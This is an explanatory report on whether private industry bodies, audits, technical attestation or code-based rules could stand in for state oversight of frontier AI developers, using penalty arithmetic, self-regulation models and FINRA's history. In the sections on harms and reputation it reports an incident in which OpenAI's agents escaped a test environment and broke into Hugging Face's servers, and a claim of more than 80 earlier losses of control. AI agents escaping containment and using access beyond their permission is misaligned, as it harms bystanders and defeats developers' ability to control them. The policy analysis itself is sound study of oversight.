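# When Industry Technical Assurance Can Substitute for State Oversight of AI

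## What state oversight does and what a replacement must supply

State oversight of an industry is the work public authorities do to make companies follow rules meant to protect other people. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft makers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stockbrokers. Private bodies do some of this work in many industries. Trade associations write codes of conduct, accountants audit company books, and an industry-funded organization, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Companies, officials and scholars disagree about whether such arrangements could do the job of a public regulator for frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The dispute also covers newer technical methods, such as cryptographic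 records of what a computer has run and rules that software enforces without any official.

The question became practical in the United States in 2026, when the federal government began to intervene in model releases without a settled procedure. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model before release at the government's request. Both companies called the moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published a plan for a federally supervised body modeled on FINRA, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a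 similar plan inside the administration. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support in the White House, and by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body with no government oversight, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

### The five tasks of oversight

Oversight consists of five tasks. Somebody has to set the rules, obtain evidence of what firms are doing, judge whether a firm has complied, penalize it if it has not, and correct the overseer's mistakes.

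Suppose a brokerage firm fails to supervise a salesperson and keeps poor records of that person's trades. FINRA has rules on both supervision and recordkeeping, which it wrote subject to the SEC's approval. Its staff gather evidence by monitoring firms, examining them and investigating suspicious activity. FINRA then decides whether the firm broke the rules, and contested cases go before what the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, calls the equivalent of administrative law judges, the officials who hear cases inside federal agencies. The penalty may be a fine, an order to repay customers, a suspension or a permanent bar from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Thomas (2026) describes this process in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, which argues for a similar body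 for AI.

An overseer can also err by doing too little. Appeals do not correct this error, because a firm that has escaped punishment has no reason to appeal. The SEC can respond by bringing its own cases against brokers and by rewriting FINRA's rules. A public power like this, used when the private scheme does not act, is a backstop.

Correction is easy to leave off the list of oversight tasks, but it needs its own place because a private overseer may lack it and still look complete from outside, with a rulebook, inspectors and a schedule of fines. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, divides an AI regulator's work into rulemaking, auditing, investigation, adjudication and enforcement, and discusses federal supervision separately, as a constraint on all five. Auditing and investigation can count as one task because both produce evidence.

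Thomas applies the tasks to AI in a hypothetical case. An industry body sets a threshold on a test of biological risk, and a developer whose model scores above it must submit further test results before release. If the results are inadequate, the body demands more safeguards or blocks the release. A developer that goes ahead anyway faces fines and the suspension of its model. If the industry body does nothing, a supervising agency can sue.

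The judgement here comes before the product is released, whereas the brokerage firm answered for something it had already done. Thomas explains the difference by arguing that the gravest AI harms may be irreversible and largely impossible to compensate. Evidence is also harder to get. An examiner can compare a broker's records with a written rule, but there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). A certificate that describes a system at one moment also stops being reliable if the system changes before the next measurement. Any replacement for a state regulator would face the same difficulties.

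### What private instruments can supply

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, usually funded by its industry, that writes and enforces rules for member firms. It is a supervised SRO when a public agency can approve, change or reverse its rules and penalties. FINRA is one example. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) notes that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing, and identifies its key features as mandatory membership, industry funding and an agency that can direct or veto what the private body does. Many industry bodies have few of these features. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes most of the major American developers, coordinates work on risk management, but it has no statutory authority or government supervisor, and membership is voluntary. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article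 from George Washington University, describes self-regulation as a range from voluntary codes to organizations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions.

Assurance is evidence and judgement that a system or company meets a stated requirement. It comes from someone other than the person relying on the claim. An airline that buys a jet, for example, relies on a certificate rather than testing the wings to destruction itself, and the certificate is only as reliable as the process behind it. One source of assurance is the audit, in which an outside party examines a company's systems and practices against stated criteria. An auditor can refuse to certify a company, which may then lose customers or legal advantages, but the auditor cannot fine it. Some proposals would have the government license the auditors. SB-813, a California bill, calls these licensed private auditors independent verification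 organizations and would give the developers they verify some protection from liability.

Technical attestation is narrower. It is a signed, checkable statement, often produced by hardware or cryptography, that a particular computation or test took place on a particular system. For example, a chip might sign a record that a given safety test ran on a given version of a model, and a regulator could check the signature instead of taking the developer's word. The record is evidence that the test ran, but it carries no penalty and doesn't establish whether the test was good or what should follow from a bad score.

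In code-based governance, software carries out the rules automatically, usually on a blockchain, in place of officials or courts. For example, a program might hold a company's deposit and confiscate it if a stated condition is met. Many such programs belong to decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are pools of funds or protocols run by code and the votes of token holders. The best known, The DAO, lost a large part of its money to an attacker in 2016. Code can combine judgement and penalty in a single step, which no auditor can do. However, it can only act on facts that reach the software as data, and can only penalize through assets the software controls.

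The table sets out what each instrument can do in principle.

| Instrument | Rules | Evidence | Judgement | Penalties | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO | Writes them for members | Examines and investigates members | Yes | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Internal appeals; outside review only if an agency supervises it |
| Audit | Applies criteria that others set | Yes, as far as the company gives access | Yes | None beyond withholding a certificate | A second auditor can repeat the work |
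| Technical attestation | None | Yes, about specific computations | None | None | Others can recheck the record, but cannot appeal to anyone |
| Code-based governance | Whatever its designers wrote in | Only data that reaches the software | Automatic | Loss of assets the software holds | Only a vote or override that the designers included |

The self-regulatory organization (SRO) comes closest to supplying all the functions of state oversight, but it is weakest at correction. The other instruments need to be combined. For example, an audit could draw on an attestation, an SRO could use the audit's findings in a disciplinary hearing, and a public agency could hear the appeal.

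### Three degrees of replacement

How much of the state's work a private scheme replaces depends largely on who makes the final decisions. Under full substitution, the private scheme does all the oversight, with no public body as a backstop. Under supervised delegation, a private body does the daily work while a public agency keeps the power to correct it, as in American brokerage. Under evidence supply, private auditors or technical tools produce the evidence and a public regulator decides how to respond. Company accounts are handled in roughly this way, with private accountants auditing them and the SEC deciding whether to act on any problems found.

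Supervised delegation includes a wide range of arrangements, because an agency can hold a power and rarely use it. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to the Cato Institute, that arrangement changed as gaps in self-regulation came to light, and in 1975 Congress made more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary actions subject to federal approval or review. A scheme can therefore keep its name and private staff while becoming much more like ordinary government administration. The degree of government control can also vary by task. Cato's proposal leaves research, standard-setting, testing and auditing to competing private bodies and reserves for federal agencies any decision that compels disclosure, imposes a sanction or shuts a developer out of the market.

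Much of the disagreement about self-regulation comes from people arguing about different degrees of it. Senator Bernie Sanders said in September 2026 that AI needed binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). That is an objection to full substitution. Thomas, who wants an SRO, shares this objection. He thinks voluntary commitments fail and would make membership compulsory by statute. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that SROs could be one piece of AI regulation but denies that they could ever be all of it, which is compatible with supervised delegation and with evidence supply. A 2025 Washington Examiner article went further, attacking the SROs Congress had already empowered as opaque private bodies exercising powers that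 belong to government. Anyone who accepts that argument must also reject supervised delegation, however watchful the agency. A year later, the same paper carried an argument that the model might be the right one for AI (*Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026).

### The case for private oversight and the case against

Speed is the reason supporters give most often. Under the brokerage model, minor rule changes take effect on publication and full revisions often take a few months, which Thomas contrasts with the pace of legislation and litigation. Supporters also cite pay. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far more than a civil service salary, and Hassabis wants industry funding so that a testing body can attract first-rate staff and pay for computing power.

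Supporters also argue that most of the people who understand how developers train and test frontier models work for those developers. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), holds that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or evaluating the developers' safeguards. Much of the relevant detail is also proprietary, and a body with developers' staff on loan to its technical committees might see more of it than an outside agency would. Finally, supporters argue that a private body would be protected from political control. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and Thomas observes that this power does not extend to a private nonprofit board.

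Few of these advantages are inherent to private bodies. Thomas concedes that Congress could let a public regulator pay market salaries, charge the industry for its budget, skip the ordinary rulemaking timetable and seat industry experts on its committees. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator those features and has repeatedly combined them in SROs. The case for private bodies on speed, pay and expertise therefore depends on a judgement about what American legislators are willing to do, and the conclusion could be different in another country. Insulation from the president is harder to provide inside government.

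Critics point first to conflict of interest. A body that depends on developers' money has reason to be lenient with them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. The conflict can also harm competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

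Another objection is that nobody elected the overseer. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want Congress to legislate, with civil society represented and more of a voice for the people AI affects. Nguyen and colleagues add that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. This objection conflicts with the argument from political control, since voters also have no control over a board that the president cannot remove. Public supervision would partly answer the objection, but the Cato Institute warns that tighter supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

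Critics also doubt that private penalties can be effective. A firm can leave a voluntary scheme when a ruling goes against its interests. The organizers of the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning have not yet set out its enforcement powers. A developer's promises to itself are even weaker. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new model releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

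## When firms comply and when an industry body enforces

Whether a firm obeys an overseer depends largely on what it would gain by disobeying. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, did not take obedience to the law for granted, and analyzed offending as a choice in which people weigh the gain against the likely punishment. In the simplest version, a firm complies when

p × S ≥ g

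Here p is the chance that an overseer detects the violation and punishes it, S is the firm's loss from being punished, and g is the firm's gain from violating. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of punishment has an expected cost of $100, so it deters violations worth up to $100. Besides fines, S includes losses from losing customers, having a product suspended or being refused service by a cloud provider.

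The condition is an approximation because it assumes that the firm cares only about the average outcome and has no other reason to comply. Many engineers and executives have other reasons, but an overseer that relied on those reasons would have little influence over the firms that most need oversight.

### Skipping two months of tests

Suppose a rule requires a developer to spend two months testing a model before release, and the developer would gain $500 million by skipping the tests and shipping early. That figure is hypothetical but not unrealistically high. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), so two months of sales came to almost $7 billion.

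The table shows the penalty needed to deter the early release, next to the maximum fines under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed | Equivalent in maximum SB 53 fines | Annual turnover at which the EU maximum is high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | 5,000 | $167 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | 1,000 | $33 billion |
| 90% | $556 million | 556 | $18.5 billion |

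SB 53, enacted in September 2025, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that gained $500 million from an early release would still keep $499 million even if it were certain to be punished for one violation. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations when one early release breaks several promises, but a court would have to find 500 of them to cancel the gain. The cap makes more sense for the law's paperwork duties, because a large developer saves little by refusing to publish a safety framework.

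Legislators chose these low figures deliberately. The maximum in SB 53 was $10 million before amendments cut it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York made a similar cut to its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes an earlier California proposal that capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% after that. Even under that formula, a developer would have to spend $5 billion on computing before the maximum first penalty reached $500 million.

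Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum grows with the company, but because it is based on the previous year, it lags when revenue rises quickly. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $138 million. It then took in $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). At that pace, the maximum fine equals little more than one day's revenue.

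The lag would matter less if growth slowed. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion in September 2026. If that became a full year's turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $2.1 billion, enough to deter a violation worth $500 million if the chance of punishment was at least 24%. But the value of a head start would probably have grown too. Three percent of annual turnover is always about eleven days of sales, and the developer in the example gains sixty days.

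Public penalties include more than fines. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those the state calls risky. Taking back the profit sets S equal to g. That alone deters a firm only if punishment is certain, because a firm with any chance of escape still expects to gain. To deter a firm with a 50% chance of being punished, the state would have to take back the $500 million and add another $500 million. At 10%, it would have to add $4.5 billion.

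Since only the product of p and S matters in the formula, a government could in theory employ few inspectors and impose very large penalties. Current AI laws prevent this by capping fines. An industry body could write larger penalties into its membership contracts, but it would first have to persuade companies to sign them.

### Harms that penalties reach too late or not at all

A penalty can take no more than the firm owns. Consider a developer worth $100 billion that could take a shortcut with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. If the shortcut is worth $2 billion to the developer, it looks profitable even if the courts are sure to award full damages. Raising the fine doesn't change this. The overseer has to stop the shortcut beforehand, or require the developer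 to hold insurance or capital against the damage.

Firms also have less financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders than harm to customers. Customers harmed by a bad product can stop buying it, which costs the developer money even without a regulator. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a bystander when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into its servers. OpenAI bears Hugging Face's losses only if a court or regulator makes it pay or it agrees to a settlement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that people who use internet-connected systems should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

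The same case shows how low the chance of detection can be. The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the alleged timing is right, an inspector who relied on the company's own reports would have found nothing while the attack was under way.

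Delay also reduces the effective penalty. A company that could earn 20% a year on its money would value a $1 billion fine due in four years at about $480 million today. The delayed fine would have to be more than twice as large as an immediate one to deter as much. If the harm is irreversible, even a prompt and very large penalty comes too late to prevent it.

### How a race raises the gain from violating

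The $500 million in the example depends on what rivals do. Suppose two developers of equal size face the same testing rule. If both wait, neither loses business. If one ships early, it takes $500 million of business from the other. If both ship early, neither gains business, and the public gets two untested models. Each developer is $500 million better off shipping early whatever its rival does, because it either takes the business or avoids losing it. Both might therefore sincerely want a rule that binds them equally and still ship early without one.

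An expected penalty of $500 million would stop this race if it applied to both developers, but not if it applied to only one. The developer under the rule would lose $500 million by waiting, and its rival would release an untested model anyway. A voluntary scheme has this weakness whenever a serious competitor stays outside it, and members who lose money as a result have a reason to leave.

Now suppose that a developer loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead, perhaps because customers who leave seldom return. Shipping early brings in $500 million if the rival waits, but saves $2 billion if the rival ships. With an expected penalty of $1 billion, each developer waits if it expects the other to wait and ships if it expects the other to ship. The same rule and the same inspectors can therefore lead both developers to comply or both to violate, depending on what each expects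 of the other. For a developer that expects its rival to ship, credible evidence that the rival is still testing would cut the gain from violating from $2 billion to $500 million. Without that evidence, the overseer would need to double the expected penalty to $2 billion.

Revenue figures suggest how much a delay might cost. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end, according to You and Bye, who also cite a report that it reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, well above OpenAI's. By late September, OpenAI's enterprise sales had more than doubled since July, according to Mills. With customers moving this quickly, a two-month delay would look expensive to any developer. But Anthropic had come from far behind, so the figures are also evidence against the idea that a lost lead is permanent. Neither source isolates the effect of a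 delayed release.

Competitive pressure can also lead a developer to weaken its own rules. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its safety framework, but the developer writes that framework and can rewrite it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that fears falling behind competitors can therefore lower its standard openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its release guarantee, without committing a violation.

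### Why an industry body would investigate its members

Handing enforcement to an SRO moves the incentive problem from the firms to the SRO, because a body funded by its members may prefer not to catch them breaking the rules. The economists Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty published a model of this problem in 2005. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assigned numerical values to the model and tested it in a laboratory.

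In the paper's version, a client hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment that returns either 200 or 20. Only the agent sees the result, so a dishonest agent can report 20 and keep the other 180. The threat of an investigation and a penalty can keep the agent honest, and so can a success fee that the client pays when the agent reports the high return. The less often anyone investigates, the larger the fee has to be. With the paper's numbers, the required fee is 180 × (1 − p)², where p is the chance that someone investigates a report of a low return. With no investigations the fee is the full 180. At a 32% chance it falls to about 83, and at 67% to about 20.

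The SRO moves first and chooses how often to investigate. It wants to maximize its members' total profits, which depend on the fee and the number of clients. Frequent investigations keep the fee small. Without any, the fee is so large that only about 15% of potential clients find the investment worthwhile. Left alone, the SRO does best with an investigation rate of 32%. It is lax because this lets its members charge more, even though they compete and never agree on a price. It still investigates sometimes because otherwise too many clients would go elsewhere.

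The government acts after seeing the SRO's choice. It wants to maximize the clients' gains, and on its own it would investigate 67% of low reports. Its investigations cost 40 each, compared with 10 for the SRO's, because it knows less about the business. The clients bear the cost either way, so the government investigates only enough to make up for the SRO's shortfall.

| SRO investigates | SRO's payoff if the government never acts | Government's best reply | SRO's payoff after that reply |
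|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 |
| 32% | 17 | Investigate another 32% | 10 |
| 67% | 11 | None | 11 |

An SRO that foresees these replies will choose 67%. If it were laxer, the government would step in, the fees would fall anyway, and the cost of public investigations would drive clients away. In equilibrium, the government investigates nobody, but the SRO is strict because the government is ready to act. William O. Douglas wanted to keep a shotgun behind the door for the same reason. The absence of government cases therefore does not show that the government is idle.

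The threat has to be credible, which means the government must be able to investigate and must prefer doing so, despite the higher cost, to leaving a lax SRO alone. The SRO's margin in this example is thin, at 11 against 10. A modest extra benefit from leniency, or some doubt about whether the government would act, could lead the SRO to choose leniency instead.

Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 participants in Prague play the SRO and the government for ten rounds. At first, fewer than half of the pairs typically made the predicted choices. In the last few rounds 50% to 60% did, compared with the 11% that random play would produce in the main version. Participants in the government's role learned quickly and gave the best reply more than 90% of the time by the end. Those in the SRO's role found it harder because they had to anticipate that reply. The experiment supports the model's reasoning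 about incentives, but participants could see the payoffs. The staff of a real SRO have to guess how an agency will react, and they may care more about their own careers than about their members' total profits.

Frontier AI also differs from brokerage in who gets hurt, which makes the prediction worse. In the model, the victims of cheating are clients, and the SRO investigates a little even without a government because it doesn't want to lose them. Bystanders harmed by a cyberattack or an epidemic have no business to withdraw. An AI industry body would have less reason than a brokerage body to be strict on their behalf, so more of the pressure would have to come from the government.

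### When the government cannot see how strict the body is

The good outcome depends on the government seeing how often the SRO actually investigates. *Self-regulation and meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) drops this assumption. In its model, the SRO announces a policy but may carry out a weaker one, and the government can't check until afterwards. The government therefore ignores the announcement, and both sides in effect choose at the same time.

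The result reverses because being strict no longer keeps the government away. The SRO stops investigating, and the government does all the work at its higher cost. In the numerical example above, the SRO's payoff falls from 11 to 8 and the government's from 13 to 6. Both would be better off if the SRO could prove that it was keeping its word. Van Koten found that fairly light supervision restores the good outcome, provided that someone verifies that the SRO carries out its announced policy.

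This matters for AI because the strictness of a safety test is hard to judge from outside. A body could announce that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge and then use easy questions, or give its testers only two days. A public agency that received only the final certificates would be in the same position as van Koten's government. To be in the better position, it would need to see the test plans, the raw results and the cases the body chose not to pursue, but it wouldn't need to repeat every test.

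### One firm's accident and everyone's reputation

An industry may have a reason to police itself even without a threat from the government. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described reputation as a commons, a resource that firms share. When outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at one firm damages the reputation of them all. Customers hesitate and legislators draft new laws. Careful firms suffer for a failure they didn't cause, which gives them a reason to monitor other firms.

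A shared reputation also encourages free-riding. Suppose there are five equal developers, and each developer that takes a $300 million precaution reduces the industry's expected losses from accidents by $1 billion. A developer acting alone would get only a fifth of that benefit, $200 million, so it doesn't take the precaution. If all five took it, each would spend $300 million and avoid $1 billion in expected losses. They would all gain from a body that could compel them to take it, though each would still prefer to be exempt. The chemical and nuclear industries both set up self-policing schemes after disasters, with very different results.

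The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack gives mixed evidence on how far AI developers share a reputation. California sued only OpenAI, but a company spokesperson described the problem as industry-wide, telling Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Customers do not seem to have punished even the company responsible, whose enterprise sales grew fast in the two months after it disclosed the attack. The attack may have slowed that growth but did not stop it. If reputational losses are this mild, developers have little reason to spend heavily on preventing each other's accidents. The prospect of new laws or lawsuits against the whole industry would probably motivate them more.

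An industry body can even weaken the pressure that reputation puts on firms. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, compared a client who judges agents by their reputations with one who relies on investigations. Investigations are more precise because they penalize only agents who have cheated. But they found that the threat of investigation by a self-regulatory organization can crowd out reputational penalties, which benefits agents and harms clients. An AI developer with a certificate from a lenient industry body might likewise keep customers who would otherwise have left after an accident.

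### Three developers or six

In some ways, companies can police one another more easily in a small field. In the example of the $300 million precaution, a developer that pays for it recovers $333 million if there are three equal developers, and so would act without compulsion, but only $167 million if there are six. A few large companies can also follow one another closely, and each has a commercial motive to expose a rival because doing so might delay the rival's release.

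Having few firms also makes it easier for them to collude. In a standard textbook model, each of n equal firms can keep to an agreement and take 1/n of the industry's profits in every period, or break it, take all the profits for one period and get nothing afterwards. The agreement holds if a dollar of next period's profit is worth at least 1 − 1/n of a dollar today. The threshold is about 67 cents for three firms and 83 cents for six, so three firms can sustain an agreement that six might not. The calculation is the same whether the firms have agreed to test thoroughly, to set tests that newcomers can't afford, or to say nothing about each other's failures.

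Which of these agreements lasts probably depends on what the companies can observe. Developers can immediately see each other's prices, release dates and lobbying positions, but not whether a rival ran its internal tests properly. A pact to delay releases or keep quiet is therefore easier to enforce than a pact to test well, so a small field on its own favors collusion. Mutual policing becomes more plausible if a neutral examiner can inspect each company and the others can trust its findings.

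Punishment is also awkward for an industry body with few members. If it has three equal members and suspends one, it loses a third of its income and perhaps its claim to speak for the industry. The other two may hesitate to vote for a severe penalty if they have had similar incidents and expect to face the same panel later.

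## How FINRA works

FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, so expelling one does it little harm. A broker that leaves FINRA usually has to leave the business, which gives FINRA power over its members that a voluntary body lacks. That power comes from federal law and took decades to develop.

### From the NASD to FINRA

The U.S. *Maloney Act* (1938) let associations of brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges register with the SEC if the SEC judged the associations able to carry out the act's purposes. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The NASD had little money, and unpaid officers and committee members ran it.

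NASD membership was voluntary, but the act allowed members to trade with one another at wholesale prices while non-members paid retail. If members sold a bond to each other for $98 and to everyone else for $100, a non-member who bought it for $100 would struggle to resell it at a profit. The SEC Historical Society calls this arrangement "government-sanctioned cartelization". The NASD therefore got much of its power over brokers from a privilege that Congress had granted.

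In 1975 Congress rewrote the part of the law that deals with SROs, extending the SEC's powers over exchanges and securities to every SRO. The aim, according to a note to the statute reproduced by CustomsMobile, was to consolidate and expand federal oversight.

By the 2000s many brokers answered to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, which had separate rulebooks and enforcement systems. In 2007 the exchange's regulatory arm handed its supervision of member firms to the NASD, which changed its name to FINRA. The exchange's arm kept responsibility for trading on the exchange, according to the SEC's announcement of the merger. The two bodies agreed to the deal privately, but the NASD needed the SEC's approval to change its by-laws. It filed the changes in March, and the SEC received 80 comment letters before publishing its approval on August 1, according to the SEC's order (2007).

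### Why brokers have to join

Almost any firm that deals with the public now has to join FINRA. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a broker must register with the SEC, and the registration does not take effect until the broker joins a registered securities association. The one general exception is for a broker that trades only on an exchange it belongs to. FINRA is the only association open to ordinary brokers.

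The SEC can grant further exemptions, so it partly decides how far FINRA's authority reaches. For decades it exempted exchange members that had no customers and traded with their own money. The exemption suited floor traders who did a little business elsewhere, but high-speed trading firms later used it to trade in large volumes across many markets without following FINRA's rules. FINRA could not require these firms to join on its own. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) closed most of this gap, and firms had to comply by September 2024. Some firms had objected that other regulators already oversaw them and that FINRA membership would cost too much.

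The law also limits FINRA's control over who joins. The U.S. Code requires its rules to let any registered broker join unless it has a disqualifying record. A rejected applicant can ask the SEC to overturn the decision, so established firms cannot simply vote to keep a competitor out.

### How a rule becomes binding

Much of the knowledge that goes into a FINRA rule comes from the industry. FINRA asks member firms for their views on possible changes, and employees of those firms sit on its advisory committees. FINRA then files the proposed text with the SEC and explains its purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites public comment.

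The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets the timetable for the SEC's review of a rule FINRA proposes. The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings, and can extend this by another 45. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. A contested rule can take about eight months after publication, on top of the time FINRA spent drafting it. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule takes effect as though the SEC had approved it.

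The SEC must approve a rule FINRA proposes if it is consistent with the securities laws, even if the SEC would have preferred a different one. But after giving public notice and hearing objections, the SEC can also add to FINRA's rulebook or delete from it, and the result legally counts as FINRA's rule.

New fees, interpretations of existing rules and administrative changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. Most substantive rules need SEC approval first, so industry support alone cannot make them binding.

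### Examinations and market surveillance

FINRA sends examiners to firms it selects by risk. It also opens examinations "for cause" when a complaint or other warning suggests misconduct. In 2025 it carried out 970 risk-based examinations and more than 6,500 cause examinations or investigations, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). That is about three risk-based examinations for every ten member firms. FINRA also assessed about 15,000 complaints from investors.

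A third source of evidence is automated surveillance. FINRA's computers processed an average of 885 billion market events a day in 2025, including orders, quotes and trades. The average in 2020 was 315 billion, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. The system covers 35 stock and options exchanges. A trader might place misleading orders on one exchange to move a price and then profit on another, and neither exchange would see the whole scheme from its own records.

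When FINRA does this work for an exchange, it acts as a paid contractor and the exchange keeps the legal responsibility. The SEC points out that FINRA therefore has less freedom than it does with its own members. FINRA can decide whether to examine a member and how far to pursue an investigation, but with a firm that belongs only to exchanges, it has to apply each exchange's rules as that exchange interprets them.

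FINRA is a private organization with its own staff and computers, but the law requires it to enforce both its own rules and the securities laws unless it has a reasonable excuse. The SEC, or an SRO acting on its instructions, must also inspect each new broker within six months of registration, although the SEC can extend this deadline by up to six months.

Much of the judgement at this stage remains private. FINRA closes many investigations without a formal case, either by taking no action or by settling the matter informally. It has recently expanded a program that encourages firms to fix problems early instead of going through a formal review. It also refers cases to public authorities, including 1,729 in 2025 that involved possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct.

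### A disciplinary case from complaint to court

If FINRA's enforcement staff decide to bring a case, the firm can settle by signing a "letter of acceptance, waiver and consent", in which it accepts a penalty and gives up its right to a hearing. Otherwise the staff file a formal complaint. FINRA counted 610 new disciplinary actions in 2023 and 730 in 2024, including settlements, complaints and minor violations. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts more narrowly, found that actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported.

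A hearing panel hears contested cases, and people who work for member firms can serve as adjudicators in some of them. A firm that loses can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry and maintains the guidelines that panels use to set penalties. FINRA handles the investigation, prosecution and judgment itself through this appeal.

FINRA must promptly notify the SEC of every final penalty, and the firm then has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC can also start a review on its own. The penalty stays in force during the review unless the SEC suspends it. The SEC considers whether the firm did what FINRA found it did, whether that broke the rules, and whether FINRA applied the rules in a way consistent with the law. If any answer is no, the SEC must cancel the penalty. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals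 court.

When the SEC reviews a FINRA penalty, the U.S. Code allows it to reduce or cancel a penalty it finds excessive, but not to increase one. If FINRA fines a firm $50,000 for misconduct that deserved $500,000, the SEC's review can only lower the fine or leave it unchanged. The appeals process therefore protects brokers from excessive penalties much better than it protects investors from lenient ones.

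The SEC has other powers for dealing with leniency. In its own cases against brokers, it can suspend a firm for up to a year, revoke its registration or expel it from FINRA. If FINRA fails, without a reasonable excuse, to enforce the rules, the SEC can also censure FINRA, restrict its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration. It can remove FINRA officers and directors for the same failure. But the SEC has to find out about the leniency before it can use any of these powers.

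### Fines, suspensions and bars

The table shows how often FINRA has suspended or removed individuals and firms, and how much restitution (repayment to customers) it has ordered. The figures come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 and its annual report for 2025.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
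| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
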